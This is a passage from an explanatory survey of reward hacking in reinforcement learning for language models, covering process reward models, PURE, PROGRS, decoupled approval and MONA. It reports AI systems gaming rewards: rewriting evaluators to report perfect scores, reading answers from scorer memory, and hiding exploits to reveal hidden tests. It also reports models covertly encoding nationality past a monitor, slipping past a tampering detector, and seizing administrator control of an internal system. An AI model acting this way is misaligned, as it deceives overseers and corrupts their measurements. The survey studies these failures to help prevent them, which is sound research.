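By the sum, the padded wrong solution is easily the best of the four. The mean removes the direct reward for length, but padding still raises the wrong solution's mean from 0.64 to 0.81. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give the general rule. If a solution has $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$, then adding $m$ steps with mean score $\bar u$ changes the mean by

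$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r),$$

which is positive whenever the new steps score better than the old ones. The minimum cannot rise when steps are only added, because the worst step is still there. But it can rise if the policy rewrites or deletes that step. In the table, deleting everything except an opening sentence gives the highest minimum of all.

Cheng and colleagues use the minimum in a training method called PURE. They noticed that researchers often rank finished solutions by their worst step but then add up the step scores in training, so the two uses of a PRM pursue different goals. If step $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, PURE gives step $t$ the return

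$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share responsibility for it, while later steps get neither credit nor blame. In practice they multiply each step's reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the worst step takes all the weight, so an ordinary program that sums rewards computes the return above. The paper uses $T = 0.1$.

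One training example shows how summing step scores differs from using PURE's weights. A policy asked to rotate a complex number around a point wrote three planning steps, which the PRM scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and then six calculation steps, several of which were wrong and had negative scores. Summing the scores gave the first planning step a return of $+2.54$ and the first wrong step a return of $-1.07$. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and calculation less likely, and the policies trained on sums learned to describe how they would solve a problem without solving it. With PURE's weights (at $T = 1$), all nine returns were negative, and the lowest, $-0.32$, was at the first wrong step.

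PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The policy that had collapsed after 25 updates with summed scores now averaged 49.3% at its best checkpoint, against 48.3% for training on answers alone, and training with PRM rewards took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. But around update 270, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to give blank answers or irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so it cannot distinguish an odd opening from a complete response. Every run that relied only on the PRM eventually failed. Tiwari and colleagues' run that ended in one repeated sentence had also used the lowest step score.

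Adding answer checks on 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept PURE's training stable and gave the best average, 53.3%. Most of that advantage came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed policy scored 82.5% and the others 60.0%. On the other four, the three policies' averages were within one point of each other. Mixed training also came first with two other starting models, by two to three points. However, a tenth of the answers was not enough in the experiments of *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

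Taking the minimum also means that every step before the worst one is still judged by what comes later. A policy can therefore still benefit from steps that set up a better score later, which is the basis of multi-step reward hacking. The runs in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* avoided this in their PRM rewards by giving each step only its own score.

### Comparing wrong solutions with each other

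A different repair keeps the answer key in charge and uses step scores mainly to rank the failures. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call their version PROGRS. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a PRM gives solution $i$ an overall score $S_i$. If the answer is right, the solution keeps that score. If it is wrong, the program subtracts the average score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem:

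$$\tilde S_i = S_i - \text{mean}(S_j : \text{answer } j \text{ is wrong}).$$

The adjusted score, times a weight $\lambda$, is then added to the ordinary GRPO advantage from the answer check.

One of their problems asks for the maximum of a fraction in four positive variables. The policy assumed that all four were equal and got $3/4$, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. Most of the reasoning was orderly, and the PRM gave the solution a score of 0.736. Wrong solutions to this problem averaged 0.643, and subtracting that average left an adjusted score of only 0.093.

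In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight solutions are right, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.58$. With $\lambda = 1$, adding a wrong solution's raw score of 0.736 would raise its advantage to $+0.16$, and training would make that solution more likely. Adding the adjusted score of 0.093 raises it only to $-0.49$, so training still discourages the solution, but a little less than the other failures. If all the answers are wrong, the answer check gives no signal, and which solutions training encourages depends only on the adjusted scores.

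Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and averaged the results over ten runs. The policy reached 74.9% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% for a policy trained on answers alone with twice as many solutions per problem. Without the subtraction, accuracy was only 67.8%, so raw step scores made the policy worse than no step scores. Part of the gain came from a separate penalty for scores that fluctuate between neighbouring steps, since accuracy was 71.8% without it. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS did best on three of six benchmarks and fell behind answer-only training on the others.

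Comparing wrong solutions with each other still leaves an incentive to exploit the PRM. If every attempt at a hard problem fails and one of them is just a harmless opening sentence with a score of 0.99, that attempt gets the largest bonus. *H$^2$R* (2026) uses a stricter rule that gives no process reward unless the answer is right. It reports that 34.2% of wrong responses would otherwise have received high process scores, partly because a policy can copy the conclusion it has been asked to prove and put invalid steps before it. Under this rule, the policy learns nothing about its steps from hard problems with no right answers, which are the problems where step feedback could help most.

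### Mixed rewards without a learned scorer

All the results so far combine two things: rewarding steps, and relying on a model to score them. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, removed the second by comparing each step's calculation with a written reference solution. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of its steps that matched the reference, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long. They compared this with an ordinary reward for the final answer and with three mixtures of the two:

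| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Step rewards led to more correct answers, which is plausible for a small model that seldom receives a reward for a whole solution. But the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the final answer, so the process reward already includes part of the outcome reward. The accuracies come from single runs, and Palandye and colleagues describe the differences as indicative. This caution applies especially to the odd result that a small weight on step rewards did worse than none.

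However, in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions by the policy trained on steps alone were logically sound throughout, compared with 40% for the policy trained on answers alone and 56% for the untrained model. The paper's abstract gives the opposite impression. The solutions by the policy trained on steps alone also differed most in length from the reference solutions, typically because they included extra steps, and they sometimes contradicted themselves. Training on a mixture with a weight of 0.1 on the answer produced the highest share of sound solutions, 60%. Matching calculations against a reference evidently does little to make them form a coherent argument. In Uesato and colleagues' process-based training, by contrast, the model imitated complete solutions.

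### Reasoning as a record

Written reasoning can also serve as evidence of why a model gave an answer or took an action. A person or a monitoring program can check it for signs of cheating, but this works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Rewarding the text can make the check unreliable, because a policy can raise its score by changing what it writes without changing its behaviour. Researchers have found that a model trained against objectionable reasoning can learn to stop writing it down while continuing the behaviour. The effect of wording on the Skywork PRM's scores is a milder case of a model adapting its text to the scorer.

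This objection applies to process supervision in general, including feedback from careful human readers. Answer checks put no direct pressure on how the reasoning reads, but they don't reward readability either. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the researchers added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. When they trained R1 to be helpful, however, the reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. They scored the reasoning as well when checking for harmful content.

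One proposed reply is to separate private reasoning from presented work at every step. The policy first reasons in private, then presents a step. An *overseer*, the person, model or procedure that judges the policy's steps, scores only what the policy presents. A monitor can still read the private reasoning and report suspicious plans, as long as its reports never affect the reward. Training still puts some pressure on the private reasoning, because a high score for the presented step also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

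An overseer loses little by judging a proof only on the steps presented. If the step is an action, such as sending an email, the overseer also needs to know its purpose and likely effects. The policy then has to present its reasons along with the action, and its reward depends partly on how the overseer judges those reasons.

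## Why feedback from observed consequences invites reward hacking

In this section, outcomes are events in the world, such as a program passing its tests or a customer giving a high rating. The policy may be able to influence how people or programs measure these outcomes. The argument against rewarding them mainly concerns cheating that takes more than one step.

### One step or several

Farquhar and colleagues define *single-step reward hacking* as a policy taking an undesired action and receiving a high reward for it. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps, at least two of which are necessary and none of which is sufficient alone.

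Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant, and the user gives the reply five stars. This is a single-step hack because one reply was enough to earn the reward. It would still be single-step at the end of a long conversation if the praise alone would have earned the stars. But suppose the user would normally see through flattery, and the chatbot first persuades her that people who criticize new businesses are usually jealous. If neither message would have earned the stars alone, the hack is multi-step.

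Farquhar and colleagues give an example from programming. A model first writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code depends on how many tests it passes. One problem is to write a function that returns "True" if a triangle has at least two equal sides and "False" otherwise. If all ten tests use triangles with two equal sides, a one-line program that always returns "True" passes them all. If half the triangles had three different sides, the same program would pass only five tests. The hack needs both steps, because code that crashes fails even easy tests. It raises the reward only when the model has trouble writing correct code, since a correct function passes thorough tests as well as easy ones.

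In the same exercise, the model can hack the tests in a single step, however thorough they are, by writing code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output.

Whether a hack is single-step or multi-step depends on how the designers divide the task. If the model wrote the tests and the code in one reply and received one reward at the end, writing easy tests and a trivial program would be a single-step hack, and an overseer would see both together. When the steps are separate, she sees ten correct tests and later a program that passes them.

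### Four premises

The argument that outcome rewards invite such hacks has four premises:

1. Measurements of real outcomes are imperfect.
2. The policy's actions can change what the measurement shows.
3. Ordinary RL credits earlier steps with later rewards, so it reinforces steps that spoil the measurement.
4. Overseers will not detect every case.

If all four hold, training will sometimes strengthen plans that nobody wanted, and nobody will correct it.

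Measures of success are usually imperfect. Chess has an exact definition of winning, but even in the computer game StarCraft, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, people may assume unstated rules such as a limit on actions per minute. Success in conversation and office work is much harder to define. An imperfect measure may still be a good one for code that somebody wrote in an ordinary attempt to solve the problem. Such code usually passes its tests if it works and fails them if it is broken, and developers can add tests as they learn. But training favours whatever scores highest, and broken code that passes its tests is likely to be more common among the top scorers than among ordinary attempts. The case for relying on an imperfect measure is therefore fairly strong for a lightly trained policy with good tests, and weak for a heavily trained one with poor tests.

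Putting the measurement out of the policy's reach can prevent some interference. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this some support. OpenAI's o3 hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench tasks as on HCAST tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. In one case, METR asked o3 for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The program searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the synchronization that the scorer needed to time the run. Running the scorer on a separate machine would prevent this, but it would not help with an assistant whose reward is customer satisfaction, because the assistant has to talk to the people who will rate it.

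The premise about credit follows from the definition of the return. With two steps and no discounting, ordinary RL credits the first step with $r_1 + r_2$. A first step that raises $r_2$ by spoiling the measurement gets the same credit as one that raises it by the same amount through good preparation. This is what researchers mean when they say that a policy has an incentive to cheat. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines incentives by which way each update pushes the policy and which policy the algorithm settles on, so the definition doesn't require the policy to want anything.

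Training can reinforce only what the policy tries, however, and the policy may never try a plan whose parts earn reward only in combination. If a policy writes easy tests for one problem in 50 and a trivial program for one in 50, the two will coincide by chance about once in 2,500 problems. But a long training run includes far more attempts than that, and the program a language model writes can depend on the tests it has already written. If every expected output is "True", it can write a program that always returns "True". A smaller discount factor would reduce the credit for such a plan, but it would reduce the credit for honest preparation just as much.

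### Patching hacks as they appear

The strongest practical objection concerns detection. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by *patching*, which means noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward function so that it stops rewarding it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this reasonable for current systems. But they say it requires overseers to recognise that the behaviour was bad, and developers to find a fix that does not break the policy and be able to switch off and replace the running system, all before serious damage occurs.

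Bad behaviour may become harder to recognize as policies improve. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be brilliant. The reward in Go is exact, so a strange strategy that keeps winning must be a good one. When the reward is imperfect, a high score cannot show whether a strange strategy is a discovery or a hack.

Developers can also train a detector and penalize whatever it catches. Uesato and colleagues tried this in 2020 in a simulated world where the agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. They trained a neural network to recognize tampering. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering and ended any episode in which the detector was more than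 50% confident of tampering. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

METR therefore recommends closing the loophole in the scoring program when a monitor finds a hack, instead of punishing the model. Closing the loophole removes the reward for that hack, whereas punishing the model leaves a reward for hacks that the monitor misses. But closing the loophole still depends on finding the hack. METR compared two methods on runs of an older Claude model, checking unusually high scores and using another model as a monitor. Together they found five hacks, of which the score check missed two and the monitor missed one.

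The amount of cheating that evaluators catch gives some reason for optimism. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR described the detection and reporting of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "a positive sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices". METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve that evaluation before publication. The reassurance is also limited to overt hacks, since we cannot tell from the hacks people caught how many they missed.

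Rewarding each step by itself would stop later rewards from counting towards earlier steps, but measurements would still be imperfect, open to influence and only partly monitored.

### A two-step example

The effect is easy to see in the programming exercise. Suppose the problem is hard enough that the policy's honest code passes only half of a thorough set of tests. Suppose also that the overseer notices that the easy tests cover little and marks them down. The numbers are invented:

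| Plan | First-step reward | Second-step reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, honest code | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Easy tests, trivial code | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The overseer preferred the thorough tests, but ordinary RL favours the manipulative plan because its total reward is higher (1.6 against 1.4). If training credits the first step only with its own reward, it favours the thorough tests (0.9 against 0.6).

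Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes easy tests, controlled by one adjustable number $\theta$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Let $C$ be the credit that each choice receives. The average policy-gradient update to $\theta$ is then proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(C_{\text{easy}} - C_{\text{thorough}}).$$

At $p = 0.1$, ordinary RL gives $0.09 \times 0.2 = +0.018$, which makes easy tests more likely. Credit for the first step alone gives $0.09 \times (-0.3) = -0.027$, which makes them less likely.

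Now suppose the overseer checks only whether each test is correct, so that both sets score 0.9. The manipulative plan's return rises to 1.9, and ordinary RL pushes towards it harder than before, by $+0.045$. With first-step credit, the difference is zero, so the reward for this step does nothing to discourage easy tests. If the policy wrote them 10% of the time before training, it may well continue to do so. The rate could also drift, because the same network produces both steps and training on the code may change how it writes tests.

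First-step credit also doesn't prevent reward hacking in the second step. If the tests are easy, a trivial program earns 1.0, and training reinforces it. If the tests are thorough, a program that looks up the expected outputs earns 1.0, while a genuine attempt at the task earns 0.5. And if the overseer preferred easy tests for their clarity, training would teach the policy to write them, but only because they look good to the overseer, not because they make the next step easier.

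### Approval instead of outcomes

The overseer's mark for the tests in this example has to include some foresight. If she gave every set the same mark, the policy would learn nothing about preparing well. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around such judgements. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer rates an action higher if she expects it to have better consequences. The agent's actions can therefore take account of the future, but only as far as she can foresee it. In chess, it chooses moves that she thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

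The overseer's ratings must also reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose the agent believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If she always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses no matter how bad a collapse would be.

Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be fairly harmless. An apathetic overseer would get an agent that does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal might actively work against its user. But an agent that looks for high ratings may find actions that only seem good to the overseer. Christiano planned to start with weak agents and simple overseers and improve both together.

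Approval has a further weakness if it arrives after the action, because the action may already have affected the feedback. Suppose the agent can press a button that adds 10 to every score it receives. The overseer gives useful work 1 and pressing the button 0. The agent then observes 1 for useful work and 10 for pressing the button, so training reinforces pressing. *Decoupled approval*, the method of Uesato and colleagues, solves this by asking the overseer about one action while the agent performs another. In its policy-gradient form, each round has four parts:

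1. In state $s$, the program samples an action $a$ from the policy and, independently, a query $k$ from the same policy.
2. The agent performs $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
3. The overseer judges $k$, and the agent observes $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $\delta$ is her true approval and $c_{s'}$ is any distortion in the new state.
4. The program updates the policy's parameters using the query alone: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the update.

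The distortion depends on $a$, but the update concerns $k$. Because the two are independent, the distortion's average contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = 0.$$

The second factor is zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. In the button example, suppose the policy chooses each action half the time. A query about useful work then returns 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and a query about the button returns 0 or 10, for an average of 5. The average for useful work is higher by 1, the same difference as without the button.

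Uesato and colleagues tested this in the world with the movable blocks, where agents had to collect apples. Some agents used policy gradients and others used Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with the tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
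| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The return counts only the apples the agent actually collected, so the first two agents' low returns mean they had almost abandoned the task. All the approval-trained agents received credit for each action separately, which accounts for most of the improvement. Those that received feedback on the action they took tampered when blocks lay on their way to the apples, but did not seek blocks out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

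The overseer in this experiment was unrealistically good because her approval came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards. Uesato and colleagues also averaged only two training runs. The proof assumes that a distortion affects every query equally, so it fails for an action that specifically improves the overseer's opinion of that same action, for example if an agent persuades her that persuasion is good. Decoupling also makes her job harder, because she has to judge actions whose results she never sees.

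In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought made a broader case for process supervision. They wrote that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. An AI business adviser could similarly learn by imitating decisions that a supervisor with good evaluation tools would consider good in advance. Training it on business returns would instead reward decisions that look good in hindsight. Stuhlmüller and Byun share the worry about gaming, and expect sufficiently capable systems to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easiest way to get a high score.

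Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that some tasks have no timely outcomes to learn from, which would be a problem even if nobody could tamper with anything. The accuracy of a forecast of a vaccine's effects over 30 years can't be used as a training reward this year, and the same is true of much policy work. Short conversations and video recommendations produce results within minutes, so AI trained on outcomes may become good at persuading people well before it becomes good at planning for them. The remedy depends on dividing long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately, and Stuhlmüller and Byun call this division the fundamental problem.

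Stuhlmüller and Byun also hoped that process-based systems, once established, would reject changes that made their parts harder to understand, though they acknowledge that systems trained end to end had already replaced more structured ones in vision and language. One reader objected that the people running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimize it for results. The later success of reasoning models trained on answer checks suggests that the reader was right about the pressure.

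### Mathematics with a fixed answer key

The argument depends on the policy being able to change what the measurement shows. This does not hold in mathematics when the outcome is whether a final answer matches a key, because the policy cannot set an easy key in one step and match it in the next. Ordinary RL still credits every line with the final reward, but no line can corrupt the check, so the credit goes to whatever leads to the right answer.

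The answer key remains an imperfect measure of reasoning, since wrong steps can lead to right answers. A policy can also take shortcuts without tampering. In the earlier fraction problem, it might try whole numbers until it finds that 14 works, since $14/(3 \times 14 - 7) = 14/35 = 2/5$. If only the answer matters to the designer, the key is almost as exact as the rules of Go, and an unexpected route is welcome. But the key measures only part of the goal if the designer wants a derivation that a pupil can learn from or that will work on other problems.

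The case for outcome-free feedback in mathematics therefore rests mainly on the value of sound steps. Even if a PRM beats an ORM on competition problems, that result does not show that step feedback prevents tampering. Similarly, the success of answer keys in training reasoning models does not show that customer ratings would be a safe reward for an assistant.

The exceptions arise when the policy can access or influence the checker. METR gave o3 a programming-contest problem, and o3 replaced the evaluator with a version that always reported a perfect score. A mathematical policy that can run code or search the web might find the answer key or alter the program that grades against it. A policy can also influence a learned proof grader through the text it writes.

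### Reports from frontier models

Evaluators have found many cases of reward hacking since 2025. In METR's tests, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software and research tasks, but in every run on one RE-Bench task. Telling it not to cheat had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for one task, with 20 runs per prompt. o3 hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. The hacking was not always due to ignorance of what the user wanted. After o3 had planned to take the answer from the scorer's memory, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

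A model earns no reward from METR's tests. METR treats the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat during training, probably on similar tasks.

Rogero collects several reports from 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online, succeeding twice and failing 16 times. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on programming tasks, and the audit classified 63% of the successful solutions as copied from a known solution.

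GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

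Some of these hacks clearly took several steps. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Seeing the tests earns no reward until the model fits its code to them, which it cannot do before seeing them. By contrast, o3 once used a single-step hack, submitting a program that redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

The most serious case in Rogero's survey occurred partly during training. For over two months, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July 2026, then revoked the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face,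 a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Patching failed because OpenAI found the problem late and the fix left another route open.

The evidence that the problem is growing is mixed. Rogero reports conflicting studies on whether more capable models hack more often. Anthropic reports that it found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight when monitoring Mythos 5.1, although an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox.

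These reports also cannot isolate the cause, because developers keep most details of their training secret. Rogero describes an experiment that comes closer, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 with assumptions about what users, developers and a grading program prefer, to test how it responds when human instructions and the grader conflict. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

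Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, could control the whole procedure because they trained small open models on simple grid games. The policy receives one reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, the visible reward comes from stepping on arrows. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it. Finer credit assignment did not solve the problem, which Çağatan and Zhao attribute to models settling on a strategy that earns reward early, before they discover a safer one. These results support the general worry about imperfect rewards, but they do not establish that credit from later rewards causes multi-step hacks.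 Testing that requires training the same policy on the same rewards with and without such credit, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

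## Training on approval of each step alone

MONA changes ordinary RL in two ways. It does not credit a step with later rewards, and it adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be to that step's reward. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Outcomes here are again events in the policy's environment.

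### Foresight without later rewards

At step $t$, ordinary RL favours the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(s_t,a) + \sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j) \right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at that step, $a$ is a possible action, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the last step. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever the environment and the policy might do later, and $\arg\max$ picks the action that makes the expression largest. MONA drops the sum over later steps and adds a new term:

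$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \right]$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ is whatever the environment gives for the step itself. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what follows, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, a single judge may combine both into one number.

An existing training program needs few changes. It splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the reward if it is not already there, and then runs the usual policy-gradient update.

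A small grid game, which Farquhar and colleagues adapted from an example by Stuart Armstrong, illustrates how a policy can learn a long plan this way. The policy has to push a block into a hole. It earns 1 when the block drops in and loses 0.01 at every step. Without approval, every step before the last earns −0.01 whichever way the policy moves, so one-step training teaches it nothing about the route. Now suppose the overseer's approval is the return she expects from the new position onwards. If the policy is $k$ steps from finishing, a step in the right direction scores

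$$-0.01 + \left[1 - 0.01(k-1)\right] = 1 - 0.01k,$$

while a step in the wrong direction leaves $k+1$ steps to go and scores $1 - 0.01(k+2)$. The right step is always worth 0.02 more, and the policy can learn the whole route although no update looks beyond one step.

Farquhar and colleagues call this foresight via reward, as opposed to foresight via optimization, which ordinary RL gets by summing later rewards. The overseer controls foresight via reward because training rewards preparation only when she can see its use. The policy may still carry out plans like hers faster or on a larger scale than people could, or propose a new plan and explain why it should work.

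### Which incentives remain

A theorem about causal diagrams makes the effect on incentives more precise. In these diagrams, arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. A policy has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could get more reward by setting that quantity directly. For a single decision, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to a reward included in the objective.

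In ordinary RL, an action affects the present state and, through it, every later state, and the rewards in all of these states count. The policy therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the action affects the future just as much, but only the immediate reward and the approval for that step count, and later states affect neither. In the programming exercise, writing easy tests therefore earns the policy no reward from the score the code later receives.

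The policy keeps an incentive to control the present state and both of its present rewards. It can still gain by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well when it will not. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is correct. If the overseer's approval depended on what happened afterwards, the diagram would need a path from later states to a reward that counts, and the incentive to control those states would return.

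### How good such a policy can be

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about performance, which they measure by the return from the environment's own reward. Both results assume that training finds the best-scoring action in every situation.

MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval for each action equals the expected return of the best possible policy from the next state onwards. This follows from Bellman's principle, a basic result in reinforcement learning, which says that a policy that knows the exact value of every state it could reach can be optimal just by choosing the best next action at each point. One-step training therefore does not itself limit performance. But the overseer would have to know how well the best possible policy would do from every state, and few overseers know anything like that.

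The more realistic result replaces the best possible policy with an expert. If approval equals the return the expert would get from the next state onwards, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. Suppose an expert driver always uses the motorway, which takes 50 minutes. A side road reaches a village in 10 minutes, and from there he would need another 30. He has never considered this route, but by his own estimates it would take 40 minutes in total, so MONA chooses the side road. It makes the same comparison at every later junction, whereas imitation would copy the motorway route. The overseer still has to estimate accurately how well the expert would do from places the expert may never have visited.

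Neither result covers safety when the environment's reward is flawed. The best policy for a flawed reward may be a hack, and an overseer whose approval is "ideal" in the theorem's sense would then approve of the hack. An overseer protects against this only if her judgement reflects what she wants and not what the environment will reward.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL on two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on the grid game.

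For the task of writing tests and then code, the researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already so good at such problems that training could hardly improve it, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer. A separate copy of the model scored the tests without considering their coverage, and the reward for the code fell by 0.002 for each character. For evaluation, each problem had its own tests, which the policy never saw.

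In ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more reward than MONA but did worse on the held-out tests. The transcripts show how this happened. After 300 to 400 updates, both policies wrote better code than at the start. For a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary policy tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA policy also tested whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. By about 500 updates, the ordinary policy tested a sorting function with ten copies of one list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which saved eight characters, or 0.016 of reward, compared with the MONA policy's program, which sorted the list.

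The rewards did not favour thorough tests. The MONA policy probably wrote them because the model already tended to write fairly varied tests, and training gave it no incentive to change. It tried easy tests during training but received no extra reward for them.

In the loan task, the policy reads a loan application, writes a summary, and then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the summary. The designers did not want it to use the applicant's nationality, but built the data so that doing so would increase the reward. They first marked each invented applicant for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, then reversed 30% of the decisions at random, and then made everyone accepted Welsh and everyone rejected English. Nationality therefore predicts every decision, while income and expenses predict only 70% of them. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a policy that ignores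 nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Another language model monitored the summaries and penalized any mention or hint of nationality.

Over five runs, the MONA policy scored close to 0.4, the best result possible without using nationality. The policy trained with ordinary RL scored nearly perfectly, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either policy. The ordinary RL policy had learned to pass on the nationality covertly in its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications and kept the correct decisions the same, that policy's score fell sharply, while the MONA policy's score did not change.

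The monitor's penalty apparently did not cause the policy to hide the information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded open mentions of nationality, but the policy still hid nationality. They suspect that the model already avoided mentioning it before this training began.

They also tested whether the hack really took two steps. Early in training, an untrained copy of the model could decide from the summaries nearly as well as the policy, so the two steps needed little coordination. Later, the policy did clearly better. MONA removes the incentive to hack in both cases because it never credits a summary with the reward for the decision.

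The grid game allows much longer plans. A camera points at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a block dropping in. If the policy first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can drop in two blocks and collect a reward of 2 instead of 1. Even if this took all 50 steps allowed, the return would be 1.5, which is more than the intended behaviour can earn. The researchers based approval on the value of each position for a policy that pushes in one block, and sometimes added random noise to imitate a poor overseer.

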